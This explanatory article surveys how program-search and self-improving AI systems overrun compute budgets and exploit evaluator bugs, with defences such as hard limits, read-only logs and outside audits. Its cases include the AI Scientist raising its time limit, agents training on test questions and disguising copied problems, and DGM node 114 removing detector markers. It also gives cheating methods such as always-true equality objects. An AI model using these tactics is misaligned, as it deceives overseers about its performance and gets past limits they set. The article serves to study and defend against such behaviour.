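# How self-improving code-generating systems exploit compute budgets and evaluation bugs

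## What does it mean for a program to hack its budget or its evaluator?

Code-generating search systems are programs that write other programs, run them, score the results automatically and keep whatever scores best. In most current systems, a large language model (a neural network that produces text and code on request) writes the programs. Older systems used random mutation or hand-written rules. Some systems, called self-improving, apply the same procedure to their own source code, usually without changing the underlying language model. Engineers use these systems to repair bugs, speed up numerical code and run machine-learning experiments.

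Nobody reads most of the code that such a search produces, so designers rely on a budget and an evaluator. The budget caps the running time or the number of calls to the language model. The evaluator is the code that runs each new program and returns its score. In documented cases, programs have run past budgets that the designers thought were binding, and have earned top scores through errors in the evaluator without doing the task.

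### The loop and what it can change

The search starts from an existing program and a task, and proposes a new version of the program, called a candidate. The evaluator runs the candidate, perhaps against a set of tests or with a timer, and returns a numerical score. The search keeps some candidates based on their scores, discards the rest, and uses the ones it kept to propose new candidates. It repeats this process until a candidate reaches the target or the budget runs out.

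GenProg, a 2009 system that repairs bugs in C programs, worked this way long before language models could write usable code. According to *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020), it takes the faulty source code, failing tests that demonstrate the bug and passing tests that show behaviour worth preserving. It generates candidate patches through a process modelled on biological evolution and gives each a fitness score, a weighted sum of the tests it passes. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), its makers, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, now think that many of its design details mattered less than showing that a machine could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

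GenProg changes the program it is repairing and leaves its own code unchanged. Other systems edit the scaffold, the ordinary code around a language model that controls how the model is prompted, what is run and what is kept. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), for example, a model rewrites the program that calls it. Training can also alter the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its responses. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort the field by whether the scaffold or the weights change. They note that scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to reverse, while weight changes consolidate slowly and carry over to many tasks.

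The part of the system that changes also determines which safeguards an edit can reach. If only the solution changes, no edit can delete a call counter in the search program, but if the system can rewrite the scaffold, an edit may delete that counter. If training changes the model's weights, the model could learn an exploit and repeat it in tasks where nobody thought to look for it. Even when only the solution changes, it runs as a program and may overwrite a file that the evaluator reads if its permissions allow it.

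### Reward hacking

Designers can rarely compute how well a system achieves the result they want (the true objective), so they have it optimise a number that approximates this (the proxy score). For a sorting routine, the true objective is to sort any list correctly, and the proxy might be the share of twenty tests that it passes. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without achieving what it was meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. "Specification gaming" and "objective hacking" mean much the same thing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several more near-synonyms, including the narrower "reward tampering", in which the learner corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by overwriting the memory that stores it.

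Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they present as the first formal definition. They work with policies, rules for choosing actions, but the idea carries over if one reads "candidate program" for "policy". A proxy and a true objective are hackable with respect to each other if there are two policies A and B such that

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B).

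Moving from A to B raises the proxy but lowers the true value. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can at most turn a real difference into a tie. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also make the proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the proxy counts each as 1, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 and cleaning the kitchen earns 1, although the owner values these outcomes at 2.5 and 3.

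Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Two such functions that rank policies differently increase in different directions, so some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, because the same argument applies within that smaller set.

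For a finite set of policies, some informative unhackable proxy always exists. This theorem doesn't show that a particular test suite is such a proxy, even if it applies to code search, which tries finitely many candidates.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it misorders any pair, even one that no search would find, and a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies produced reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) therefore judges hacking against a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated. In the paper's traffic simulation, self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers, and the true objective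 is a short total commute. A policy hacks its reward if it optimises the proxy but leaves commutes longer than typical human driving would.

In a code search, the natural baseline is the program the search started from. With that baseline, both formal definitions are narrower than engineers' use of the term, because they require the true value to fall. Suppose a candidate leaves a slow routine as slow as before but makes the timer report a tenfold speed-up. The true value has not fallen, so the change is not a hack under either definition. Engineers would still call it a hack, and their broader sense is the useful one for code.

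### Overruns and false scores

Exceeding a budget and getting an undeserved score are different failures. Suppose a designer allows a search one hour, but it runs for six and returns a routine that really is faster. The evaluator scored the routine correctly, but the designer has paid for compute that nobody approved and cannot fairly compare the result with that of a rival search that stopped on time. A routine that finishes in a second and passes because of a bug in the tests has an undeserved score but has broken no limit. The two failures overlap when the score itself measures resource use, as when a candidate interferes with the timer that measures its speed.

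A budget also helps guard against false scores. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the true reward at first rises with the proxy, then collapses as the proxy keeps climbing. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires either restricting the set of available policies or limiting the optimisation. A compute cap limits the optimisation, so a search that evades its cap may also reach the point where the score no longer tracks the true reward.

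How well a cap holds depends on where it sits. A soft budget is a limit stated in a prompt, a comment or editable code, and it works only if the program respects it. Here is one in a short Python script:

```
start = time.time()
while time.time() - start < 60:
    try_next_candidate()
```

The script checks the clock only between candidates, so a candidate that takes ten minutes makes it run about ten minutes over its one-minute limit, even if the script is never edited. A self-improving system with write access to the file can also raise the limit from 60 seconds to 6000, or remove the time check while tidying up the loop.

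With a hard limit, something that the limited program cannot edit does the enforcing: the operating system, say, or a separate service that meters calls to a language model. The same minute, as a hard limit, is a command outside the script:

```
timeout -s KILL 60 python search.py
```

The `timeout` utility acts as a supervisor. It starts the script, keeps its own clock and kills the script after sixty seconds, whatever number is in the script's loop. This limit is hard only as long as the script cannot alter the command or the supervisor. It also restricts only the quantity it measures, and GenProg was an early example of this.

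### Cases from before language models

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed programs, robots and simulated creatures by artificial selection. Three concern GenProg, and two of its makers, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, are co-authors. In one project, the designers capped the processor time each candidate program could use, to stop runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. They never finished, but they stayed within the cap because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time; a limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

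The other two are evaluator failures. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The winning repair made the program always return an empty list. This passed because an empty list has no elements out of order, and the tests evidently did not check that the output contained the input numbers. In a different experiment, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with a correct answer in a text file. After several generations, many programs that were clearly still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the comparison code treated a missing file as a perfect match for every candidate.

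In the sorting case, the tests worked as written but were too weak. Weak tests are the more common problem in program repair. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* uses the term overfitting for a patch that passes the tests but breaks requirements that no test covers, sometimes by deleting functionality or opening a security hole. The case of the missing answer files was worse because a candidate changed the evaluator's inputs, which also corrupted its competitors' scores.

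Testing candidates in a separate environment does not necessarily prevent this, as Charles Ofria found with small self-copying programs (the story is in the same collection). He wanted to study how they withstand harmful mutations, which required removing every mutation that made them copy themselves faster. His system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a time and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria randomised the inputs, but programs then evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent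 in the real environment.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show that such things happen but not how often.

Eurisko is the oldest of these cases and the closest to a modern self-improving system. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 as a program that would discover new concepts in fields such as circuit design and war games, along with new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding more concepts. The heuristics were entries in its database, so one heuristic could modify another. Each entry had a Worth, a number from 0 to 1000 that reflected how useful it had been. Eurisko could also modify its control loop, but by Lenat's account its attempts to rewrite its own control code always ended in bugs. It computed its own time and space limits for each task, so those limits were soft budgets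 in the sense used here.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that one of the first heuristics the program synthesised, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why at first. When they monitored it, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing. Worth was a proxy for usefulness, and any rule in the system could alter the credit records that linked the two. In the version told in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the heuristic searches the pool of new concepts for the most valuable ones and adds its name to those.

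A person caught it. Ren and colleagues argue that Eurisko's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and pruned the useless heuristics by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of their survey, had made the same criticism in 1987. It fits Johnson's account, in which Lenat left the program running overnight and weeded out its mistakes in the morning.

Lenat found this general kind of manipulation harder to prevent than to detect, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and would have had the same access to any safeguard he added. He settled on a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

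## How have automated research agents treated limits on time, storage and compute?

An automated research agent is a program that uses a language model to plan experiments, write and run the code for them, and report the results with little or no human help. A single experiment can occupy an expensive processor for hours, so designers usually cap the running time. One agent, the AI Scientist, became known for working around its cap. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in August 2024 with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia.

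### How the AI Scientist runs experiments

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) aims to automate machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper, for less than $15 per paper. A person supplies a small working program as a template, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. The system proposes changes to the program, tests them, writes up the results and reviews its own paper.

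The incidents happened in the testing stage. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model, plans up to five experiments and edits a script called `experiment.py` for each one. A separate program, the runner, executes the script. If the script crashes or takes too long, the runner returns the error to Aider, which edits the script and can retry up to four times. The model therefore receives a time-out in the same form as a bug, as a problem to fix in the code.

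*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives the time limit as two hours (7,200 seconds) per experiment. This limit applies to each execution, not the whole project, so five experiments, each with a first attempt and four retries, could take 50 hours without any execution exceeding it.

### Three incidents

Lu and colleagues report three incidents in their 2024 paper's passage on safe code execution, and acknowledge that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing". A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections code can reach.

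In one run, the model added a command to the experiment script that launched the script again. Each copy started another until someone intervened. In another run, the edited script saved so many checkpoints (copies of a partly trained model) that they took up nearly a terabyte of storage. In some runs that exceeded the time limit, the model edited the code to allow more time instead of trying to shorten the experiment.

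Only the time-limit edits clearly involve a restriction that the designers had set in advance. The relaunching script is a runaway program, which human programmers also write by accident, and the checkpoints wasted disk space with no obvious benefit to the experiment.

### The dispute over the time limit

Sakana published screenshots of the relaunching script and of a time-limit edit as examples of the system modifying its own code. A commenter who had read the released code disputed that description in an online discussion of the paper.

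A time limit could sit in either of two places. This simplified sketch, which is not Sakana's code, shows both:

```
# experiment.py, which the model edits
if time.time() - og_t0 > 7200:
    stop_training()

# the runner, which the model does not edit
run("python experiment.py", timeout=7200)
```

In the released version, the runner enforces the limit, but the screenshot shows an edit to lines in `experiment.py` that compare the current time with a variable called `og_t0`. The released templates use that variable to measure training time, but never to stop a run. The commenter inferred that an earlier template had its own time limit and that the model had changed that limit.

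If so, the model changed a soft time limit in an experiment file that its task required it to edit. It did not modify itself or the program that supervised it. The commenter also found nothing in the released prompts that mentioned the time limit or prohibited changing it. As far as anyone can tell from those prompts, the model had no reason to treat the limit differently from any other setting in the script.

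The edit may have gained no time, depending on whether the runner had its own time limit at that stage of development. Suppose the model changes 7200 to 14400 in the upper fragment. The experiment gets four hours if that check is the only one, but a runner with its own two-hour limit still kills the script after two. The model was responding to a message that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds, and either check could have produced that message.

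The commenter could not match the screenshots to any experiment logs Sakana released with the code. Without the original script, outsiders cannot tell whether a comment beside the limit warned against changing it, or whether the edited experiment ran past two hours. The commenter asked for clarification on the project's public code page, but it is unclear whether Sakana replied.

The relaunching script may have a simpler explanation. The commenter thought the model had misread the prompt as a request to put the run command into the script. The prompt contained the sentence "After you complete each change, we will run the command", then the command, then a line in capitals requiring the proposed change to use that command format. This reading fits the model's own explanation, which was that the edit would make the next experiment start automatically after the current one.

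Another participant in the discussion compared the model to a junior engineer who raises a timeout so that a failing test will pass. Such an engineer has misunderstood the task without deceiving anyone, but the participant still counted the result as misaligned behaviour. That seems fair. The incident is weak evidence that the model knowingly broke a rule, because nobody has shown that there was one. It is better evidence of a design mistake, because the developers wanted short experiments but returned each overrun to the model as an error to fix, and they apparently put the limit where the model could edit it.

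*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, retells the story but leaves it unclear whether the edit gave the AI Scientist more time. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both the paper and the AI Scientist. The paper keeps the original description, in which the system modifies "its own execution script", and adds that the edit raised the limit from two hours to four. It also describes the environment as a "controlled sandbox" with hardcoded time limits, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal direct sandboxing" of the 2024 paper. If the limits were fixed outside the script, the edit cannot have given the system more time. *AI Finds A Way* also reports that the system did such things "occasionally" while it generated hundreds of papers in a week, which is too vague to give a rate.

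The *Nature* article also describes a second version of the AI Scientist, which writes its own starting script and explores many variants in parallel. Lu and colleagues allow each variant at most one hour. The work has four stages, and the last two end when the allocated compute budget runs out, so those stages have a limit on total compute as well as on the time for each run. Lu and colleagues also call in general terms for more research to ensure that open-ended, exploratory AI proceeds safely.

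*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a different research agent, which runs studies with human participants. Its coding agent sets the timeout for its own code, up to a hard ceiling, so it can give a slow statistical model more time. The system also monitors storage and enforces hard limits on it. Under these rules, the disputed change from two hours to four would have been an ordinary decision if the ceiling allowed it, and a storage cap below a terabyte would have stopped the checkpoints.

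### Ten hours on one processor

Other agents work under fixed limits. Autoresearch (2026), a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fixes the running time. PostTrainBench (2026), a benchmark, fixes both the time and the hardware, and also counted how often agents broke the rules.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent receives one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. It must raise the model's score on that benchmark as much as possible. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

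The prompt includes the ten-hour limit, and the agent can run `timer.sh` to see how much time it has left. The prompt also has rules against training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the evaluation script, or starting from any model except the one supplied. A second language model checks the code from each run for forbidden training data or a forbidden model. If it finds either, the run receives the score of the untrained base model.

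| Rule | Means of enforcement | Breaches that Rank and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Finish within ten hours | Limit in the prompt, with a clock the agent can check | None |
| Use the OpenAI key only for evaluation | Written instruction | 1 |
| Submit only a model trained from the supplied one | Written instruction and judge | 1, plus a case in early trials |
| Do not train on test questions | Written instruction and judge | 23 flags across five agents in an extended audit, plus repeated cases with a sixth |
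| Leave the evaluation code alone | Written instruction | A case in early trials |

Rank and colleagues do not say what stops a run at the ten-hour mark. A port of the benchmark to another test platform lists an agent timeout among the features it reproduces, which suggests that something outside the agent stops the run.

Most agents stopped long before the deadline and so had nothing to gain by tampering with the clock, which makes their clean record on time less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours, leaving about seven hours unused. When the researchers offered 20 hours, agents often stopped well before the ten-hour mark, and the researchers dropped the experiment.

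In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 ran short of time while training a model to write Python functions, using about 203,000 examples. After nearly six hours the training was 38% complete and needed another nine hours, and then the command timed out. The agent checked the timer, saw just under four hours left, cut the data to 20,000 examples and processed more of them at a time. This training run finished, and after another round of training the model solved 37.3% of the test problems, up from none. The whole task took 9 hours and 20 minutes.

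Opus 4.5 made the experiment smaller, which the AI Scientist had failed to do. The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Opus 4.5 is a much newer model, its prompt stated the allowance at the start, and it had a clock to consult. The Opus 4.5 evidence is also a single log, which the researchers chose to illustrate how agents approach the task.

A fixed time limit may constrain agents more as they learn to use more of the time. The best agent scores 27.9% in the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, up from 23.2% in the first version, with the same ten-hour limit. *TrainExplorer* (2026) applies that limit to agents built on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

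### Breaches of permission

The incident in PostTrainBench closest to a compute overrun involved a key to OpenAI's paid API. The agents need the key to measure their progress because some of the evaluations use an OpenAI model as a grader. A written instruction forbids them to use it for anything else.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a model for creative writing under this restriction. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through the interface, and switched to public datasets. After several failed training runs, around the seventh hour, it ran a script that called another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to generate training examples. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

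The agent had obtained computing power beyond its one processor, and a meter on that processor would not have detected it. The restriction existed only as text, so it could fail once that text disappeared from what the model was reading over a long session.

The breaches involving test data were more frequent and often more blatant. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, over 84 runs. Eight of the 12 concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In one case it copied the problems and changed only the function names, by adding a suffix, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit.

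Other cases look more like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained three of the four base models on test questions from BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. The public copy stores these questions under the label "train", and the agent often failed to recognise them as test data.

After its own training attempts produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 broke the rule about base models by submitting the finished assistant version that the base model's developers had already released. It explained this in a note inside the script. In another run, a Claude agent also considered using a finished version, but it reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

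Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break more rules, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score (23.2%) and the most flags. Their ranking supports this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and received no flags.

The flag counts also depend on a judge that, as the researchers acknowledge, can both miss violations and flag runs that had none. Its instructions cover training data and the choice of model, but not misuse of the key or changes to the evaluation code. There may therefore have been more misuse of the key than the single reported case.

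## What happens when a self-rewriting agent can see or alter what its evaluator reads?

The agents in PostTrainBench trained other models and did not edit their own code. A self-rewriting agent edits the program it runs on, and that program may also write the logs that the evaluator uses to compute the score. How the agent can get a false score then depends on its access to the evaluator.

An agent with read access can see the evaluator's code, tests or expected answers. An agent that can alter the evaluator's inputs can change a log, an output file or a returned value without changing the scoring code. An agent with write access to the evaluator can change the scoring code or the tests. An agent can have one kind of access without the others. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the scoring code was hidden from the agent, but the agent could write the log that this code read.

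### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with test scores. Its system, the DGM, keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which is a Python scaffold around a fixed language model. The first agent has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files.

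In each iteration the DGM picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The DGM then tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for picking parents.

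Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects. The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50.0%. A separate search on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, even though its search had not used that benchmark. These gains look real, because a flaw in the SWE-bench evaluator would not explain the agent's score on Polyglot.

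### How node 114 got a perfect score

A side experiment examined false claims of tool use. When its input grew long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a command and its result as plain text without running anything. One invented log listed six passing tests for Django, a web framework, with a total running time of 0.001 seconds. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which took part in the project, reports that such logs then entered the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

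Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to fix this, which required a way to detect it. Whenever a tool actually ran, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log beside the tool's name, input and result. A model that invented a tool call would imitate this format, including the markers. The detector therefore searched the model's plain text for markers and counted each one as a false claim.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. A task earned up to one point if the detector found no false claims. A task that passed this check could earn up to one more point if the model had used tools in all its calls. The agent's score was the average across tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

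Over 150 iterations, one agent reached the maximum. Node 114 (the agents are numbered as nodes in a family tree) needed only two modifications from the starting agent. The decisive edit looked like this, in simplified form:

```
# before
log.append({TOOL_USED_MARKER: tool_name})
log.append({TOOL_RESULT_MARKER: tool_result})

# after
log.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": tool_name,
                                "result": tool_result}})
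```

The new code still logs every tool call, but under ordinary labels. The model could therefore keep inventing tool calls without the detector finding any markers in them. Zhang and colleagues confirm that node 114 had not solved the underlying problem.

A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a "structured format instead of text markers", which reads like routine cleanup. The comment does not show whether the model had inferred what the markers were for. Still, the edit broke an explicit instruction, and nobody has shown that the AI Scientist broke one when it changed its time limit.

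Node 96 came second with 1.67, the score for full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text when the code found that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard node 96 as a partial solution, reached without hacking. Deleting a false claim keeps the agent from later taking it for fact, but it also removes the text that the detector searches, so the score may overstate how far the model itself had improved.

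The DGM's search could not detect the important difference between the two agents. It picks parents roughly in proportion to their scores, so it would be more likely to pick node 114 than node 96 until node 114 had more offspring.

Zhang and colleagues say this kind of hacking happened more often when the agents could see the detector's code. They give no rate for either condition, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hiding the code did not prevent the hacking at node 114, where the agent could not read the detector but still controlled its input.

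### The record that exposed it

The archive stores each agent's changes as a diff against its parent's code. Sakana AI says the deleted markers were found quickly because of this record. The company reports "some cases" of marker removal, but the paper documents it only in node 114.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to review the record of changes from the DGM's published main runs. The model flagged 63.1% of the iterations. Of its findings, 30% concerned code that records results, the kind of code that node 114 changed. The best agents at the end of the runs still had an average of 3.5 findings each, some of them from the first ten iterations.

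Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks any of seven integrity conditions, such as the requirement that a record match the event it describes. An edit can count even if it doesn't raise the score, regardless of the model's intent. To measure Luna's accuracy, the researchers planted both tampering and harmless edits in real changes. Luna caught 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. Because one iteration can contain many edits, false alarms may make up a good part of the 63.1%. That figure is closer to the share of iterations worth reviewing than to a rate of cheating.

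Where the log is kept also matters. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, advise designers to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. This stops an agent from rewriting a finished log, but node 114 had changed what went into the log. In *Truthgate* (2026), a test setup for coding agents, the host computer records every tool call in its own signed log, which the agent cannot access. A detector could use such a log to compare the calls reported in the model's output with the calls that took place, regardless of what the agent's own logging code did.

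### Agents that found the answers

An agent that can only read its evaluator's files can still exploit the evaluation if those files include the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In these systems, one language model rewrites the instructions given to another and keeps the version that scores best. A language model also does much of the scoring.

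In early runs, the agents had file tools and worked in folders that still held the results of previous evaluations. One agent worked on its task for eleven steps, found it ambiguous and searched its folder. It opened the cached results and copied the expected answer for that case word for word. Runs with this exploit scored 47 out of 47 on a set of commercial contracts. In a sandbox without the cached files or any tools, the same instructions scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). Across six test sets, the exploited runs all scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

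The clean sandbox removed the tools along with the answers, so the loss of tools may explain some of that difference. Wahi found that some agents without tools timed out while trying to open a reference file that their instructions told them to read. A run with tools but no cached answers would have separated the two effects.

One of the 47 contract cases exposed the leak by accident. Its expected answer wrongly listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that, so a perfect score meant that the agent had seen the answer. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries.

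Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed had cheated. On the tasks from SWE-bench, they also varied whether agents could edit the tests, only read them, or not see them at all.

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which was how Claude Opus 4.1 mostly cheated, but two other methods still worked. A program can recognise the exact input in the test and return the demanded answer, which requires only read access to the tests. It can also return an object whose equality check always evaluates to true. This leaves the test file unchanged but manipulates a value the test reads.

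Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. This follows partly from the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. The result shows that hiding the tests removes the means of cheating, but not whether agents would still try. Agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks when they could not see the tests.

### Errors that nobody planted

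Wahi sorts eleven evaluation failures into four classes: biased judges, faults in the scoring code, incorrect answer labels and reward hacking. In several of these failures, the optimiser had no access to the evaluator beyond the scores it returned, and followed the evaluator's mistakes.

In the oddest case, an optimiser was supposed to improve the instructions of a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5, but it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and a fault in the scoring code silently filled in a 3 for every codebase. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the instructions with the placeholder as the best version.

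In another case, a bug in the data pipeline had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the evaluator scored this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, so the wrong label affected every later run rather than just one test score.

An optimiser could discover weaknesses in its judges from the score alone. One judge favoured certain keywords in the agent's explanations. The optimiser added a stock preamble full of them, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not find defects any more precisely than before.

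Wahi also tried to repair a code-quality judge by rewriting its scoring guide. Over four rounds, the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. The reference scores are not very reliable, since a language model tuned to human ratings supplied 39 of the 54.

Wahi's answer is to keep the language-model judge but let ordinary code overrule it. Before the judge sees a proposed change, a program rejects it if it

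- adds more than one example, or normally more than two edits to the instructions;
- tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands;
- breaks the agreed output format or leaves instructions that no longer parse.

If the judge approves the change, the system reruns the tests and restores the old version when the score drops. For larger test sets, it also holds back some cases from the optimiser.

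Under these rules, the system logged 13 rejections and reversals in about fifty iterations. Six involved changes that lowered the score after the judge had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi's tally is a little generous because it includes the placeholder incident, which by Wahi's description the system let through and only a person caught. All the figures come from single runs with one family of models, on internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

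### Agents that write their own tests

Self-improving agents often work on problems that have no tests, so they write their own. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliable such tests are. It uses the term "verifier-deployment gap" for the difference between an agent's score on its own tests and its performance in an evaluation it cannot see.

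Researchers had language models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model edited both the program and its tests, then saw the test results. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under conditions hidden from the model, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous action. They did not show the model these scores.

Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games, making 35 programs in total. Every program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its model's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's programs scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests in all five games, yet in the hidden evaluation its Pong program scored −21, the worst possible result, and its Seaquest program scored 0. The undisclosed change in conditions must account for some of the gap, but the programs should still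 have beaten random play.

None of this requires an intention to cheat. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how it happens in software generally. A builder who misreads the specification bases both the program and its tests on the same misreading, so the tests pass. In the Atari experiments, models also found good strategies and then removed them in later edits without detecting the loss. In one run of Breakout, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

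Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any acceptance rule that uses only evidence visible to the agent. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a candidate that is no worse than the current program, and β the probability that it accepts one that is worse. The rule accepts the sound candidates with probability 1 − α and the worse ones with probability β. The difference between these cannot exceed TV, the largest difference in probability that the two groups give to any visible outcome. Therefore

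α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

If sound and worse candidates produce almost the same test results, with a total variation distance of 0.1, the rates of rejecting sound candidates and accepting worse ones add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for a coin toss. This limit is loose when the agent's tests separate the two groups, so it does not imply that self-written tests are useless in general.

Two stricter rules for the tests did not help. One forbade the model to weaken its tests, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. In Breakout, four of six models had lower hidden scores under each rule than with neither rule.

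The researchers' remedy, SEAL, lets the agent keep its tests but adds an outside audit. A fixed program runs the current version and the candidate on hidden game instances and scores them b and c, respectively. It accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. The audit tells the agent only whether it accepted the candidate. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. The table gives the hidden Breakout scores, averaged over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

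| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | Outside audit, scores shown to the agent | Outside audit, scores hidden (SEAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
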